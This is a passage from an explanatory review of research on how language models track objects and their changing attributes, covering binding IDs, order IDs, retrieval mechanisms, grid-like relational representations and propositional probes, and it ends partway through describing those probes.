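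To check whether the models were relying on associations such as the one between keys and drawers, the researchers rewrote the stories with other objects. Some were made-up words, such as "kel" in place of "key". Others were very unlikely things to find while tidying, such as a volcano, a cathedral or happiness. The models assigned these stories far lower probabilities than the ordinary ones, by a factor of at least 10¹⁷ for the made-up words, yet their accuracy stayed within three percentage points. The base models' accuracy therefore depended on the number of objects and moves, but not on how strange the objects were. This fits better with the models keeping records that sometimes fail than with their using correlations alone.

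### Why small models pass one test and fail the other

According to Kim and colleagues, models needed billions of parameters and training on a great deal of code to do well on the boxes task. Drożdż and Heilbron found human-level tracking in a model with 410 million parameters, and they suggest that the procedural style of the boxes task explains much of the gap. The two tests also differ in how much of the text a model must use. In the tidying stories, the model has to say where an object is. In all the examples the researchers give, the answer is the destination in the last sentence that moves the object, so a model could find that sentence and ignore the rest of the story. No single sentence gives the contents of Box 6, so the model has to combine the first description with two operations and leave out the glass.

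The tests also differ in scoring. A model that guesses on the implicit test is right half the time, while on the boxes task a single missing object makes the whole answer wrong. Answer format also affected scores within the tidying study. The smallest instruction-tuned OLMo 2 model scored 78.0% when it only had to prefer the right sentence and 55.3% when it had to write the place. The Pythia models did no better than chance when they had to write an answer.

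The choice between two sentences may also be easier than it looks. In the published examples for the two simplest levels, the correct sentence repeats more of the places mentioned in the story than the incorrect one, so a model that merely favours repeated words would choose correctly. In some of the more complex examples, the incorrect sentence has the character take the object from a place the story never mentions. Using made-up objects does not control for this, because the place names stay the same. The near-perfect scores of the 70-billion-parameter models are more convincing, because those models also had to name the place themselves.

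Small models therefore seem able to use information about where an object went, but much less able to combine several changes into a complete answer. The study also does not show that models can learn to track objects without training on code, because, as Drożdż and Heilbron point out, the training data for both Pythia and OLMo 2 included some.

Their stories also test only one attribute, location. No object changes colour or turns into something else, as eggs and flour do when mixed into batter. The texts are a few sentences long, with one character and simple events from a fixed template. A model could score perfectly on them and still lose track of Ann's car in a novel, or in a conversation where Bob is wrong about its colour.

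### Whether there is an object to follow

Before a model can follow an object, it has to determine whether the text has introduced one. By Karttunen's pronoun test, "Ann owns a car" introduces a car, while "Ann doesn't own a car" normally doesn't. *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity* (Schuster and Linzen, 2022) tests GPT-2 and GPT-3 on this contrast and three others that Karttunen's work suggests: getting something versus wanting to get it, knowing versus doubting that something happened, and managing versus failing to do something.

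The first test used pairs of sentences about one object, such as "Michael baked a cake" and "Michael didn't bake a cake". It compared the probability that models gave to the continuation "and it was the best thing at the picnic", which makes sense only if there is a cake, with that of "and it's not a big deal", which fits both sentences. For three of the four types of pair, models nearly always gave the continuation about the object a higher relative probability when the object existed. With "know" and "doubt" they did no better than chance, but people's choices were also less clear-cut. Many participants accepted "I doubt that Carla got a pet rat" followed by a remark that it is noisy at night, presumably because they took the noise as the reason for the doubt.

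A model could pass this test by learning that the "it" after a negated sentence often refers to nothing in particular. Schuster and Linzen therefore put two objects in each text, as in "John owns a dog but he doesn't own a cat", and compared "The dog follows him wherever he goes" with the same sentence about the cat. People almost always chose the dog. GPT-3 did better than chance on all four contrasts but worse than people. Schuster and Linzen then swapped the animals and the order of the two halves, which gave four versions of each text, and counted a model as successful only if it was right on all four. GPT-3 succeeded only slightly more than half the time. In 52.3% of cases, the smallest GPT-2 model preferred the same animal in all four versions, regardless of which one John owned.

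The models also made this error when they wrote freely. More than 20% of the continuations from GPT-3 and the largest GPT-2 model referred back to something the text had not introduced. For example, after a sentence in which Chris failed to knit a bag, GPT-3 wrote "The bag is not stuffed."

A model also has to register how many objects a text introduces. Zhu and Frank (2024), in *LIEDER*, used sentences like "John owns a dog and Mark owns a dog too". After this sentence, "The dogs are very cute" is natural, but "The dog is very cute" is odd because it is unclear which dog it means. Seven models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT families almost always recognised that there is no dog to refer to when neither man owns one, but they had more trouble with two dogs. The researchers compared the likelihood of "The dog is very cute" after a text with two dogs and after one in which only John owns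 a dog. People rated the sentence higher after the text with one dog in 75% of cases, and only the largest Llama 3 model did better than chance.

The models scored higher when the text said that Mark owned "a different dog". Zhu and Frank conclude that the models often fail to treat a second "a dog" as introducing a new animal. But the same models nearly always assigned "The dogs are very cute" a higher probability after the text with two dogs than after a text with one. This is hard to explain if they had represented only one dog. They may instead have treated "the dog" as referring to the one mentioned last. Both models and people preferred "the dog" when the owner appeared in the second half of the sentence.

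Other results suggest that particular words affect the models too much. *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that models correctly preferred "It was just away on the meadow" after a sentence saying that a farmer owned a cow rather than after one saying that he didn't. When the researchers added "In fact" to the start of the second sentence, every model's preference reversed, while people's judgments hardly changed. Similarly, models did well on "Either there was no manuscript, or it was hidden by the librarian", but without "either" their performance fell to about chance on one comparison and their preference reversed on another.

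All these tests require the probabilities a model assigns to words, which companies often do not provide for their newest models. Zhu and colleagues could test only Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters and two older GPT models. Their results may not hold for the models people use in 2026.

Bu, Levine and Zeldes (2025), in *DiscoTrack*, tested a more recent model, GPT-5, with ordinary questions about real documents. One task was to decide whether two phrases referred to the same thing. The wrong pairs were chosen because they had misled another program. GPT-5 was right in 72.0% of the English cases without solved examples and 75.4% with them. When it had to count how often a document mentioned a given person or thing, including by pronouns, it gave the exact number about one time in ten. Two human annotators did better on all the English tasks in a sample of 30 questions each. However,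 the correct count depends partly on what the annotation guidelines treat as a mention, so a wrong count does not necessarily mean that GPT-5 confused one person with another. The tasks also test only who or what a phrase refers to, not what has changed.

### Tracking changes across long texts

In *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested models on 39 complete novels with an average length of about 150,000 tokens. They gave the models each book in portions of 2,000 tokens and repeated the same multiple-choice questions after every portion. The correct answer to a question changed an average of 4.7 times per book. Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly 75.5% of the time. Its accuracy fell from 80.3% on the questions whose answers changed least often to 73.0% on those whose answers changed most often. On artificial texts of 128,000 tokens, its overall accuracy was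 66.3%, and the corresponding fall was from 70.3% to 55.6%.

Some models changed their answers when nothing relevant had happened, and others kept an old answer after it stopped being true. In the story about Ann and Bob, a model would make the first mistake if it called the van green after Ann repainted her car, and the second if it still called the car red. The tests that use novels are closer to ordinary reading than the ones that use boxes, but a model may have learned how some of the novels end during training. The artificial texts avoid this problem.

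The hardest long tests involve many more changes. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In one task, each of 100 tables has five cups with three balls hidden under them. The text lists swaps of two cups, one after another, and the model has to report where the three balls at one table end up. A person with pen and paper could do this perfectly, given enough time. Other tasks involve piles of coins that grow, shrink and change places, and a market in which traders place and cancel orders.

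With texts of 512,000 tokens, the leading models were nearly perfect at finding a stated fact. On the cups, coins and market orders, they often did no better than simple baselines and sometimes did worse. For the cups, the baseline is guessing, which places each ball correctly one time in five. Yen's group had told the models not to solve these tasks with code. The tasks would be much easier for a model that could write and run a short program, so the results are better evidence of what models can do unaided than of what they can do with ordinary tools.

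Longer reasoning did not solve the problem. Yen and colleagues tested models on texts of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens. Raising the limit on reasoning from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens sometimes improved performance, but it levelled off beyond that. One Qwen model listed the swaps one by one and ran out of space at number 817. Reasoning did improve accuracy on the artificial texts that Kim, Lee and their group used, where the answer to a question changes only a few times and a model has much less to write down.

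In the tidying stories, a model can locate a postcard from the last sentence that moves it. The cup game also removes this shortcut, because working out where a ball is after the last swap requires its position before that swap, which depends on the swap before it, and so on back to the start. One missed swap can make every later position wrong. A model that fails on such a long chain may therefore still keep reliable records of objects that change once or twice, like Ann's car. None of the models that led the chess rankings in November 2026 was among the 30, so it is not yet known how much further the newest ones can follow the cups.

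## How a model ties an attribute to its object

A model must represent which things belong together to answer what Box 6 contains or which ball is under which cup. "The car is red. The van is blue" and "The car is blue. The van is red" contain the same words, so a model that represents the words also needs a way to tie each colour to its vehicle. Psychologists call this the *binding problem*, and Treisman studied it in human vision.

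The pairing is new in this text, so the model has to hold it in its activations. Linking each colour to the nearest vehicle would work for these sentences but not for "The car and the van are red and blue respectively", where the van is blue but the colour nearest to "van" is "red".

### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models solve the problem with abstract labels, which they call *binding IDs*. Their account has four steps:

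1. The model gives each pair of an entity and an attribute its own ID, which doesn't depend on what the words are. The first pair gets ID 0 and the second gets ID 1.
2. At the entity's token, the model stores both the entity and the ID.
3. At the attribute's token, it stores both the attribute and the same ID.
4. When a question names an entity, the model looks for the attribute with the matching ID.

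The simplest way for one vector to hold two pieces of information is to be the sum of two vectors. Feng and Steinhardt therefore proposed this formula for an attribute *a* with ID *k*:

Γ(a, k) = f(a) + b(k)

Here Γ is the model's activation at the attribute's token, f(a) is the part that represents the content, such as "red", and b(k) is the *binding vector*. The formula for an entity has the same form. The binding vectors for an entity and its attribute can differ, as long as the model can match them when asked a question.

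The experiments mainly used LLaMA 30B, a model with 30 billion parameters. In a typical text, Alice lived in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, and the model had to name the city Bob lived in. To answer "Bangkok", it had to connect Bob with Thailand and recall Thailand's capital.

The first experiment used activation patching. In the car and van example, the researchers would run the model on a second text, "The bus is yellow. The bike is white", and copy its activations at "yellow" over those at "red" in the first text. Both words have ID 0, so the model's answer for the car should change to yellow, while its answer for the van should stay blue. LLaMA's answers about people and cities changed in this way. The researchers kept the activations at all other words fixed, so the change could not have come from the new word affecting the activations at later words.

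The next experiment tested whether the model matches people to countries by their positions in the text. LLaMA and Pythia models apply position information separately at each layer, so the researchers could change a vector's apparent position without altering its contents. They swapped the apparent positions of the two people, and then of the two countries. A model that matched by position would have swapped its answers. Moving the people made almost no difference. Moving a country later in the text made it a slightly more likely answer to either question, which the researchers attribute to a general bias towards recent words.

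The most direct test changed only the binding vectors. Nobody can observe b(0) or b(1) separately from the content, but their difference is easy to estimate. The researchers averaged the activations at each attribute over 500 texts, then subtracted the first attribute's average from the second's. The countries varied at random, so their content cancelled out and left b(1) − b(0). Adding this difference to "red" and subtracting it from "blue" would have the following effect:

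| Word | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| car | f(car) + b(0) | f(car) + b(0) |
| red | f(red) + b(0) | f(red) + **b(1)** |
| van | f(van) + b(1) | f(van) + b(1) |
| blue | f(blue) + b(1) | f(blue) + **b(0)** |

The text still describes the car as red. But when asked about the car, the model retrieves the colour with ID 0, which is now "blue", and answers that the car is blue. Swapping the binding vectors of the car and the van would have the same effect. Swapping both sets should restore the original answers, because each vehicle would again match its own colour.

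The results for people and cities fit these predictions closely. The table shows how often the model's answers matched the original text, after correcting for its general bias toward some answers.

| Binding vectors swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| People | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

With random vectors of the same length, accuracy stayed at 97% or above, so the model responds to these particular directions and not to just any disturbance of that size.

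The swap also changed the conclusions the model drew. A harder task added facts, for example that the person living in Paris likes tan, and then asked which colour Elizabeth likes. The model had to get from Elizabeth to France, then to Paris, then to tan. LLaMA 65B answered 73% of questions about the first person correctly and 79% about the second. Swapping one set of binding vectors reduced both figures to between 24% and 28%, and swapping both sets brought them back to 71% and 77%.

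Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model in the LLaMA and Pythia families, and the interventions worked better in larger models. The IDs also seem to transfer between tasks. In texts about three people and three countries, the researchers replaced the binding vectors with ones estimated from the same task or from other tasks. Vectors from the same task gave 88% accuracy. Vectors from texts that listed all the people before all the countries gave 87%, those from texts about favourite foods 80%, and those from texts about coloured shapes 71%. Random vectors gave 31%, about the same as guessing.

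However, the mechanism isn't universal. In one task, Tulu, a 13-billion-parameter model, was given answer options such as "A: Positive" before a film review and had to choose a letter. It stored each letter and its option together at the end of the option, without using an abstract ID to connect them. The main experiments also used only two or three pairs, all in short texts from fixed templates.

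### Labels that follow the order of the text

In nearly all of those texts, the first entity belonged with the first attribute and the second with the second, so "ID 0" could just mean "first". Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found evidence for this in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*. They used a version of the boxes task with no moves, in which seven statements such as "The coffee is in Box Z" come before a question about one box. They looked for the directions in which Llama 2 7B's activations at the box's letter in the question varied most. In the middle layers, the activations for the boxes lay along one of these directions in the order the text introduced the boxes. The paper calls a box's place in this order its *order ID*.

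They then moved the activation for the first box along this direction in equal steps. In one text, the boxes held, in order, coffee, a stone, a map, a coat, a string, a watch and some meat. The model's original answer for the first box, Box Z, was the coffee. After one step its answer was the stone, after two and three steps the map, and after four the string. The repeated map and the missing coat suggest that each order ID covers a range along the direction, so one step may stay within a range or skip the next one. Over 1,000 texts, the most common answer after a given number of steps was usually the object that many places further along. In the story about the vehicles, one step would change the model's answer from the car's colour to the van's.

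The order ID represents a pair's place in the sequence of pairs, not its token position. When the researchers put filler such as "I will find out that" at the start of a text, every box moved to a later token position, but the order direction hardly responded to the amount of filler. This helps explain why Feng and Steinhardt could move vectors around without changing the model's answers. A vector that already contains "first" still contains it when it is made to appear later in the text.

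Dai and colleagues saw the same pattern in models from the Llama 3, Qwen 1.5 and Pythia families. They also tested texts that mentioned the same objects and boxes in the same order without relating them, for example by saying that the coffee and Box Z were scattered around. The order IDs of the objects and boxes still corresponded almost as closely as before, so the order ID alone does not show that the coffee is in Box Z. Similarly, if a text mentions a red flag, a car, a blue flag and a van, "red" and "car" may both count as first, although the text does not describe the car as red. The model would have to represent the relation in some other way. The study looked only at activations in the question, so it does not show how the model assigns the order while reading the text.

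### Three ways of finding the answer

Counting works well for two vehicles but might not for twenty. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested lists of up to 20 groups of related words and found that models use three mechanisms at once.

- The *positional* mechanism finds the group by its place in the list. To find the colour of the second vehicle, the model goes to the second group.
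- The *lexical* mechanism uses the word in the question. In "The car is red", the model can store "car" at the position of "red" as it reads. A later question about the car leads it to the colour stored with "car".
- The *reflexive* mechanism uses a direct pointer to the answer word.

The third mechanism is necessary because a transformer cannot pass information from later words to earlier ones. If the question is "Which vehicle is red?", the answer is "car", which came before "red" in the text, so the model could not have stored "red" at the position of "car". It can store a pointer to "car" at the position of "red" instead. When "red" appears in the question, the model retrieves this pointer and follows it back to "car".

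In ordinary reading, all three mechanisms lead to the same answer. To separate them, the researchers took the vector at the last token of one text, just before the model retrieved its answer, and put it into another text where the mechanisms would disagree. Here is their design with vehicles and colours:

- The first text says that the car is red, the van is blue, the bike is green and the truck is white. It asks for the colour of the truck.
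- The second says that the van is red, the car is green, the bike is blue and the truck is white. It asks for the colour of the car.

The table shows what the model would answer about the first text after receiving the vector from the second.

| What the vector carries over | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|
| The place of the group, which is second | blue |
| The word in the question, "car" | red |
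| A pointer to the answer, "green" | green |
| Nothing that affects the answer | white |

The third row does not rule out that the vector contains the answer "green" itself, rather than a pointer to it. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used answers that did not appear in the receiving text. If the second text said that the car was yellow, a vector containing the answer should make the model say "yellow", while a pointer would have nothing to point to in the receiving text. At the layer just before retrieval, the model did not give the missing word, but one layer later it did. The model therefore carried a pointer first and retrieved the word afterwards.

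The study tested nine models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. All nine did a task about objects in boxes and another about musicians. Two of them did all ten tasks, which included ones about Python dictionaries and laboratory experiments. The positional mechanism dominated for groups at the beginning and end of a list. In the middle of lists of 20 groups, it explained only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's answers after the transplant. There the model relied more on the lexical mechanism if the answer was the last word of its group, and more on the reflexive mechanism if it was the first.

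The researchers then combined the mechanisms in a formula that predicts how strongly the model favours the answer from each group *i*:

score(i) = a bell curve centred on the group at the transplanted place + a bonus if *i* is the group that contains the word from the question + a bonus if *i* is the group that the pointer leads to

They fitted the width of the curve and the sizes of the bonuses to the model's behaviour. On a scale from 0 to 1, the formula's predictions scored about 0.95 for how well they matched Gemma's actual probabilities. A formula that used only the exact place in the list scored 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 from giving every group the same probability. Position alone explains very little of the model's behaviour on long lists, although it explained short lists well.

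### What goes wrong in long lists

The width of the bell curve reflects how precisely the model represents a place in the list. Simple classifiers could easily recognise the activations of the first and last groups, but those of the middle groups overlapped, and the overlap grew as the list got longer. The model distinguishes first from second much better than ninth from tenth. When the model's answer after a transplant matched none of the three mechanisms' predictions, it usually came from a group close to the one the positional mechanism indicated. If the model were asked for the colour of the tenth of twenty vehicles, this imprecision would lead it to give the colour of the ninth or eleventh, unless the other mechanisms corrected it.

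The problem got worse when Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the groups, until the text contained 10,000 tokens of filler. The lexical mechanism weakened, and positional information about the first half of the list almost disappeared, except for the first group. The researchers suggest that this may explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

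It is less clear that models mix up neighbours when they make mistakes on their own. In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave models lists of names, each with a one-word task, followed by a block of unrelated text and a question about one name. The wrong answers came from neighbouring entries no more often than chance would predict. A name's position in the list helped predict whether the model would get it wrong, and the similarity of its vector to those of the other names added almost nothing to the prediction. This counts against the idea that models fail simply because the vectors for different entities become too similar. The models also did best on early names, and their accuracy did not recover at the end of the list. The unrelated text before the question may explain why this differs from Gur-Arieh's results, since Gur-Arieh's main experiments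 had none.

The same study measured how many pairs a model can handle. It defined the limit as the number of pairs at which accuracy fell below the midpoint between the model's single-pair accuracy and chance. For 29 models with up to 12 billion parameters, the limit ranged from 3 to at least 24, the most the test could measure. The median was 3 for models with training recipes from before 2023 and 16 for those with newer recipes. Size made little difference in the Pythia family, where the limit stayed between 3 and 6 from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Feng and Steinhardt had found clear binding IDs in the larger Pythia models, so a model can have a mechanism that works for two or three pairs and still fail with ten.

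Unrelated text between the list and the question reduced accuracy even when the number of pairs stayed the same. With eight pairs, the median accuracy of eight models was 54% when the question came straight after the list and 20% when 256 tokens of unrelated text separated them.

As with the errors in chess, these scores cannot show whether a model failed to store a pairing or failed to find it. Ravulapalli and Chadha make the point with a simple formula. If *s* is the probability that the model retains a pairing, *a* is the probability that it can then access it, and *g* is the probability of guessing correctly, then

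accuracy = g + (1 − g) × s × a

A model that retains half the pairings and can access every one it retains gets the same score as a model that retains all the pairings but can access only half. Only an experiment on the activations could distinguish the two.

### How binding emerges in training

Nobody programs binding IDs into a language model, so they must come from training. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, investigated whether binding IDs depend more on the network's design or on the variety of its training data. They trained small networks from scratch on artificial tasks so that they could change one factor at a time.

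In their binding task, the network read two pairs and then one of the two entities again, as in "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", and had to produce "tall". The real inputs were arbitrary symbols in new combinations, so the network could not learn in advance which attribute went with which entity. The researchers averaged the network's activations at the final symbol, separately for questions about the first pair and questions about the second. They then subtracted one average and added the other, which should switch the ID without changing the name. The *flip rate* is how often the network then gave the other entity's attribute. They estimated the averages from half of the entities and tested them on the other half, so a high flip rate meant the ID worked for new entities too.

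The flip rate depended heavily on the variety of the training data. It was 100% when any symbol could be an entity or an attribute, but 44% when every symbol had played only one of those roles in training. It was 23% with a vocabulary of only five symbols, and at or close to 100% with larger vocabularies. The design of the network mattered much less. A multilayer perceptron, a simpler network without attention, also reached 100%.

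Li and Webb ran a wider set of experiments on a different task. They gave the network three symbols in the pattern ABA or ABB, and it had to complete a new example in the same pattern. Here too, they swapped the part of the activations that represented the abstract role.

| What they varied | Change | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | From 200 to 100,000 | From near 0% to 100% |
| Size of vocabulary | From 50 symbols to 500 or more | From 0% to close to 100% |
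| Number of patterns, with 100 symbols | From 2 to 10 | From 5% to 95% |
| Symbols that played only one role in training | From none to all | From 98% to near 0% |

The networks in the last row answered ordinary test questions almost perfectly, no matter how many symbols had a fixed role. They could do this without the abstract mechanism by learning which symbols usually filled which role. When the researchers reversed the roles, networks trained with fixed roles and a small vocabulary failed. Ordinary accuracy scores would not have revealed this weakness, which is the kind Marcus suspects in language models. In networks with the smallest vocabularies, the abstract mechanism appeared only when the researchers continued training long after accuracy was high.

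*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) also describes learning in stages. A transformer learned to find the value of a variable in short programs, where one variable could take its value from another. Its accuracy rose from 56% to 99% between training steps 34,000 and 105,400. By the end of that phase, the length of the chain of variables no longer affected accuracy.

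These results may help explain why extra training on code improved some models' scores on the boxes task. Programmers choose names freely and assign them many kinds of values, so a model cannot learn the pairs in advance. Ordinary text is more predictable, since "red" is nearly always an attribute and "car" is usually an entity. But Li and Webb did not train on code or ordinary text, so this connection is only plausible. Their binding task had just two pairs, and they defined the IDs by whether the question was about the first or the second pair, so the experiment cannot distinguish a general binding ID from an order ID.

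### An object record or a pointer between words

A model that ties "red" to "car" with a shared label may have a record of the car, or it may only have a way of retrieving one word from the other.

The more modest reading has good support. The label "0" contains nothing about a car, and Dai's group found nearly the same order labels on words that the text did not relate to each other. The reflexive mechanism is a pointer to an earlier word. In "The car is red", the vector at "car" cannot contain the colour, but Ravulapalli and Chadha point out that later vectors can still refer to it as an address. They add that a model could answer every question in their test by looking up fixed pairs, without learning anything about how objects change.

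However, a discourse referent has no content of its own either, and a binding ID could do the same job as the *y* that links car(y) and red(y) in Kamp's notation. An object file also separates the reference to an object from its features. On this reading, the model's record of the car is all the vectors that carry its label, even though they are at different places in the text. Feng and Steinhardt's evidence fits this reading fairly well, since their IDs did not depend on the words, worked in several tasks and affected the model's conclusions. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, also found that several attributes of one entity share an entity label, which is closer to a file card than a link between two words would be.

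One difference between the two readings is that a record should be available for many kinds of question. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) examined this in Qwen3 32B. They wrote 10,000 texts that each described eight characters, using four sentences per character to suggest a trait such as patience or bravery. A probe could read both the current character's trait and the previous character's trait from the activations at the end of each sentence. The model represented the two traits in largely separate directions, which they call the *current-entity* and *prior-entity slots*.

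They then used simple lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool" to test how the model used this information. When asked who came after Alice, the model used the information about Alice stored at Bob's words. When asked who was tall, it used only the activations at Alice's own words. Changing the information about Alice at Bob's words did not affect this second answer, although a probe could read her trait there. So the model had a second copy of Alice's trait, but used it only for questions about the relation between the two characters.

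Bogdan and Lindsey also tested sentences in which one word has to be tied to two people at once: "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." They asked the models, for instance, what Bob prepares. Qwen3 32B did barely better than guessing, and much larger open models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 235B, often answered incorrectly. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where the model can store one fact at each name.

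This pattern suggests that many models attach a binding to a word, and that a word has trouble holding two bindings. Discourse referents have no such limit, since *y* can appear in any number of conditions. The failure favours the view that these models have pointers between words, or at most records that depend heavily on how the text is phrased. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently on the same sentences. For these two models, the study examined only their answers, so it is unclear whether they store two bindings on one word or use another method.

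## Whether one object's attributes are stored together

Most objects in a text have more than one attribute. If the story about Ann and Bob began "The car is small and red. The van is big and blue", a reader would have to connect two attributes to each vehicle. An object file keeps everything about the car in one place, including its size and colour. A language model could similarly collect "small" and "red" in a single vector, or it could leave each attribute at the word that expresses it and fetch the one needed to answer a question. Both designs give the same answers to simple questions, so researchers have to look inside the model to tell which one it uses.

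### What patching would show

A complete record of the car could not be at the word "car", because the attributes come after it. The full stop is more likely, since it comes after everything the sentence says about the car. Suppose researchers copy one vector from a second text, in which the car is huge and yellow, into the first text and hold all the other vectors fixed. They do this in layers late enough for any record to be complete. The table shows how the model should then describe the car.

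| Position of the copied vector | If the full stop holds a record | If each attribute stays at its own word |
|---|---|---|
| The size word | small and red | huge and red |
| The colour word | small and red | small and yellow |
| The full stop | huge and yellow | small and red |

If the model kept a record, attention heads would copy the answer from the full stop whether the question was about size or colour, but without one they would copy from a different word for each question.

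### Fetching one attribute at a time

Han and McClelland (2025) compared these two designs in the NeurIPS workshop paper *Language models can associate objects with their features without forming integrated representations*. A language model read texts that gave each of two objects a size and a colour. In one text, a table was "small and orange" and a phone was "green and big", and the model had to complete a statement about the phone's colour. The table's colour comes second and the phone's comes first, so always taking the second attribute would give the wrong answer, "big".

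Han and McClelland used causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of an input's effect on the output passes through a particular component. They found a small set of attention heads in the upper layers that located the attribute in question and copied only that attribute. These heads were necessary and sufficient for the task. Han and McClelland conclude that language models do not rely on integrated representations of objects to complete it.

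This is good evidence about how one model does one task, but the task gives a model little reason to use a record. Each question asks for one kind of attribute of one object, so the model only needs to retrieve a single word. "Which thing is both small and orange?" would be a harder test, because the model would have to combine two attributes of the same object. The result also supports the claim that the model does not rely on integrated representations better than it supports the claim in the paper's title, that the model does not form them. A model could build a record in its lower layers and not use it when a question asks only for a colour.

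Some evidence suggests that models combine information at one position when a question calls for it. Bogdan and Lindsey asked Qwen3 32B whether any neighbouring characters in a list had opposite traits. In "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", they changed the vector at "cool" so that it represented the previous character as uncool. The model became more likely to report a conflict when they made this change at the input to the feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately, but not when they made it to the keys and values that attention uses. The model therefore seems to have compared the two traits within a single vector. The experiment shows that a model can use two attributes stored at the same position, but it does not reveal an object file, because the traits belonged to two different people.

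### A grid of objects and attributes

In their 2026 study, Dai and colleagues found an arrangement that looks more like a shared record. Their texts described three objects, each with four attributes. In one of them, all the attributes were countries:

| | 1. Manufactured in | 2. Designed in | 3. Exported to | 4. Banned in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Boot | Mexico | Jordan | Turkey | India |
| 2. Radio | Japan | Brazil | France | Canada |
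| 3. Chair | Sweden | Argentina | Australia | Spain |

A language model turned each table into a short story. The researchers then numbered the objects and the relations in the order the text introduced them, and labeled each country with the number of its object and the number of its relation to that object. France is (2, 3) because the radio is the second object and export is the third relation. Every attribute is a country, so the word alone does not identify the relation.

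The researchers took the vector at each country's name from a middle layer of Llama 3 8B and applied partial least squares regression, which finds the directions in which the vectors and the number pairs vary together most strongly. Two to five directions were enough to predict both numbers almost perfectly, although each vector has 4,096 dimensions. The countries formed a rough grid when the researchers plotted them along the two strongest directions. One axis separated the objects and the other separated the relations, so each pair of numbers had its own region, or *cell*. The same pattern appeared in Qwen3 8B and in texts about people's jobs, relatives, possessions and favourite cities.

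The grid reflects more than word order. In some texts, the researchers shuffled the attributes of the second and third objects. The directions they found in these texts still predicted the numbers in the original texts, with a score of around 0.8, where 1 is perfect. Other stories introduced a window, moved on to a glass and a keyboard, and then returned to the window. The method could still recover which object each attribute belonged to. This matters for the comparison with object files because a story rarely gives all the information about Ann's car in one sentence. Relations with similar meanings, such as "works as" and "serves as", also had similar coordinates, so the relation axis reflects meaning as well as order.

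To test whether the model uses the grid, Dai and colleagues moved the vectors of individual attributes around it:

new vector = old vector + α × Wᵀ(*p* − W × old vector)

Here W projects a vector onto the grid, *p* is the target point, Wᵀ turns the movement on the grid back into a change in the full vector, and α sets the size of the change. Each question included an example of a relation without naming it, so the model had to infer the relation. For instance, one text said that Sean was from Phoenix and lived in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lived in Berlin. The answer to "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" was Berlin.

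The model gave the correct attribute its highest score when its vector was in its original cell, and the score fell smoothly as the researchers moved the vector away. Stronger disturbances along the grid's directions made the model's answers much less accurate, while disturbances in random directions had little or no effect. When the researchers moved "Perm" in the question one step along the relation axis, the score of the original answer fell and the score of Jose's next attribute rose. Moving "Jose" along the object axis similarly raised the score of the next person's corresponding attribute. The model appears to take the relation from the example and the object from the name, combine them at the last word of the question, and look for the attribute with matching coordinates.

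The evidence that different subjects share the same grid is weaker. Directions from one subject did not always work for another until the researchers added a correction vector. Because they calculated a separate correction for each cell, the correction itself may have supplied some of the information about the cell, as they acknowledge. The main experiments also used only machine-written stories with three objects each, and they do not show how a model chooses which things in a text to number.

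### Whether the two findings conflict

The grid has one row per object, but the attributes in a row are not stored together as they would be in an object file. "Mexico" is still in the vector at the word "Mexico", and "Jordan" in the vector at "Jordan". They share only a coordinate that marks them as belonging to the boot. This is compatible with the heads that Han and McClelland found, since a head that retrieves the boot's place of design could search for the coordinates (1, 2) and copy the one word that has them. Nobody has yet shown that those heads use such a grid, so this plausible way of combining the two results still needs to be tested in a single model.

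Whether a row counts as a record depends on the definition of a record. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) requires an object's features to act as a unit, so that when the object's representation appears or disappears, all its features are affected equally. A shared coordinate alone does not meet this criterion, because moving "red" from the car's row to the van's could leave the car's size where it was. Dai and colleagues moved stored attributes one at a time and recorded the score of the attribute they had moved, so their experiment does not show whether the others would follow. A better test would change one thing about the car and check whether the model's answers about its colour, size and owner all changed together.

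Human memory does not fully meet this criterion either. Li, Fukuda and Barense (2022) found that people can remember an object's individual features more precisely than the combination of them, and concluded that memory contains both integrated and independent representations of features. In Green and Quilty-Dunn's account, an object file has separate slots for different kinds of feature, all linked to the same object. The attributes in a row of the grid are also linked to a single object. A model could therefore have something like an object file even if no single vector contains all of the car's attributes.

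### Assembling statements from activations

If a model leaves attributes at separate words and marks which object they belong to, a researcher should be able to collect them and write out the record. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, did this with the language model Tulu 2. Each of their texts described two people and gave each person's country, occupation and favourite food. Their *propositional probes* turn the model's activations into statements such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse) in three steps:

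1. Four simple probes, for names, countries, occupations and foods, examine the vector at every token. Each probe either picks a word from its list or reports that none is present.
2. For every country, occupation and food they find, the researchers calculate how strongly its vector is bound to the vector of each name.
3. They pair it with the name that has the highest score and write down the statement.

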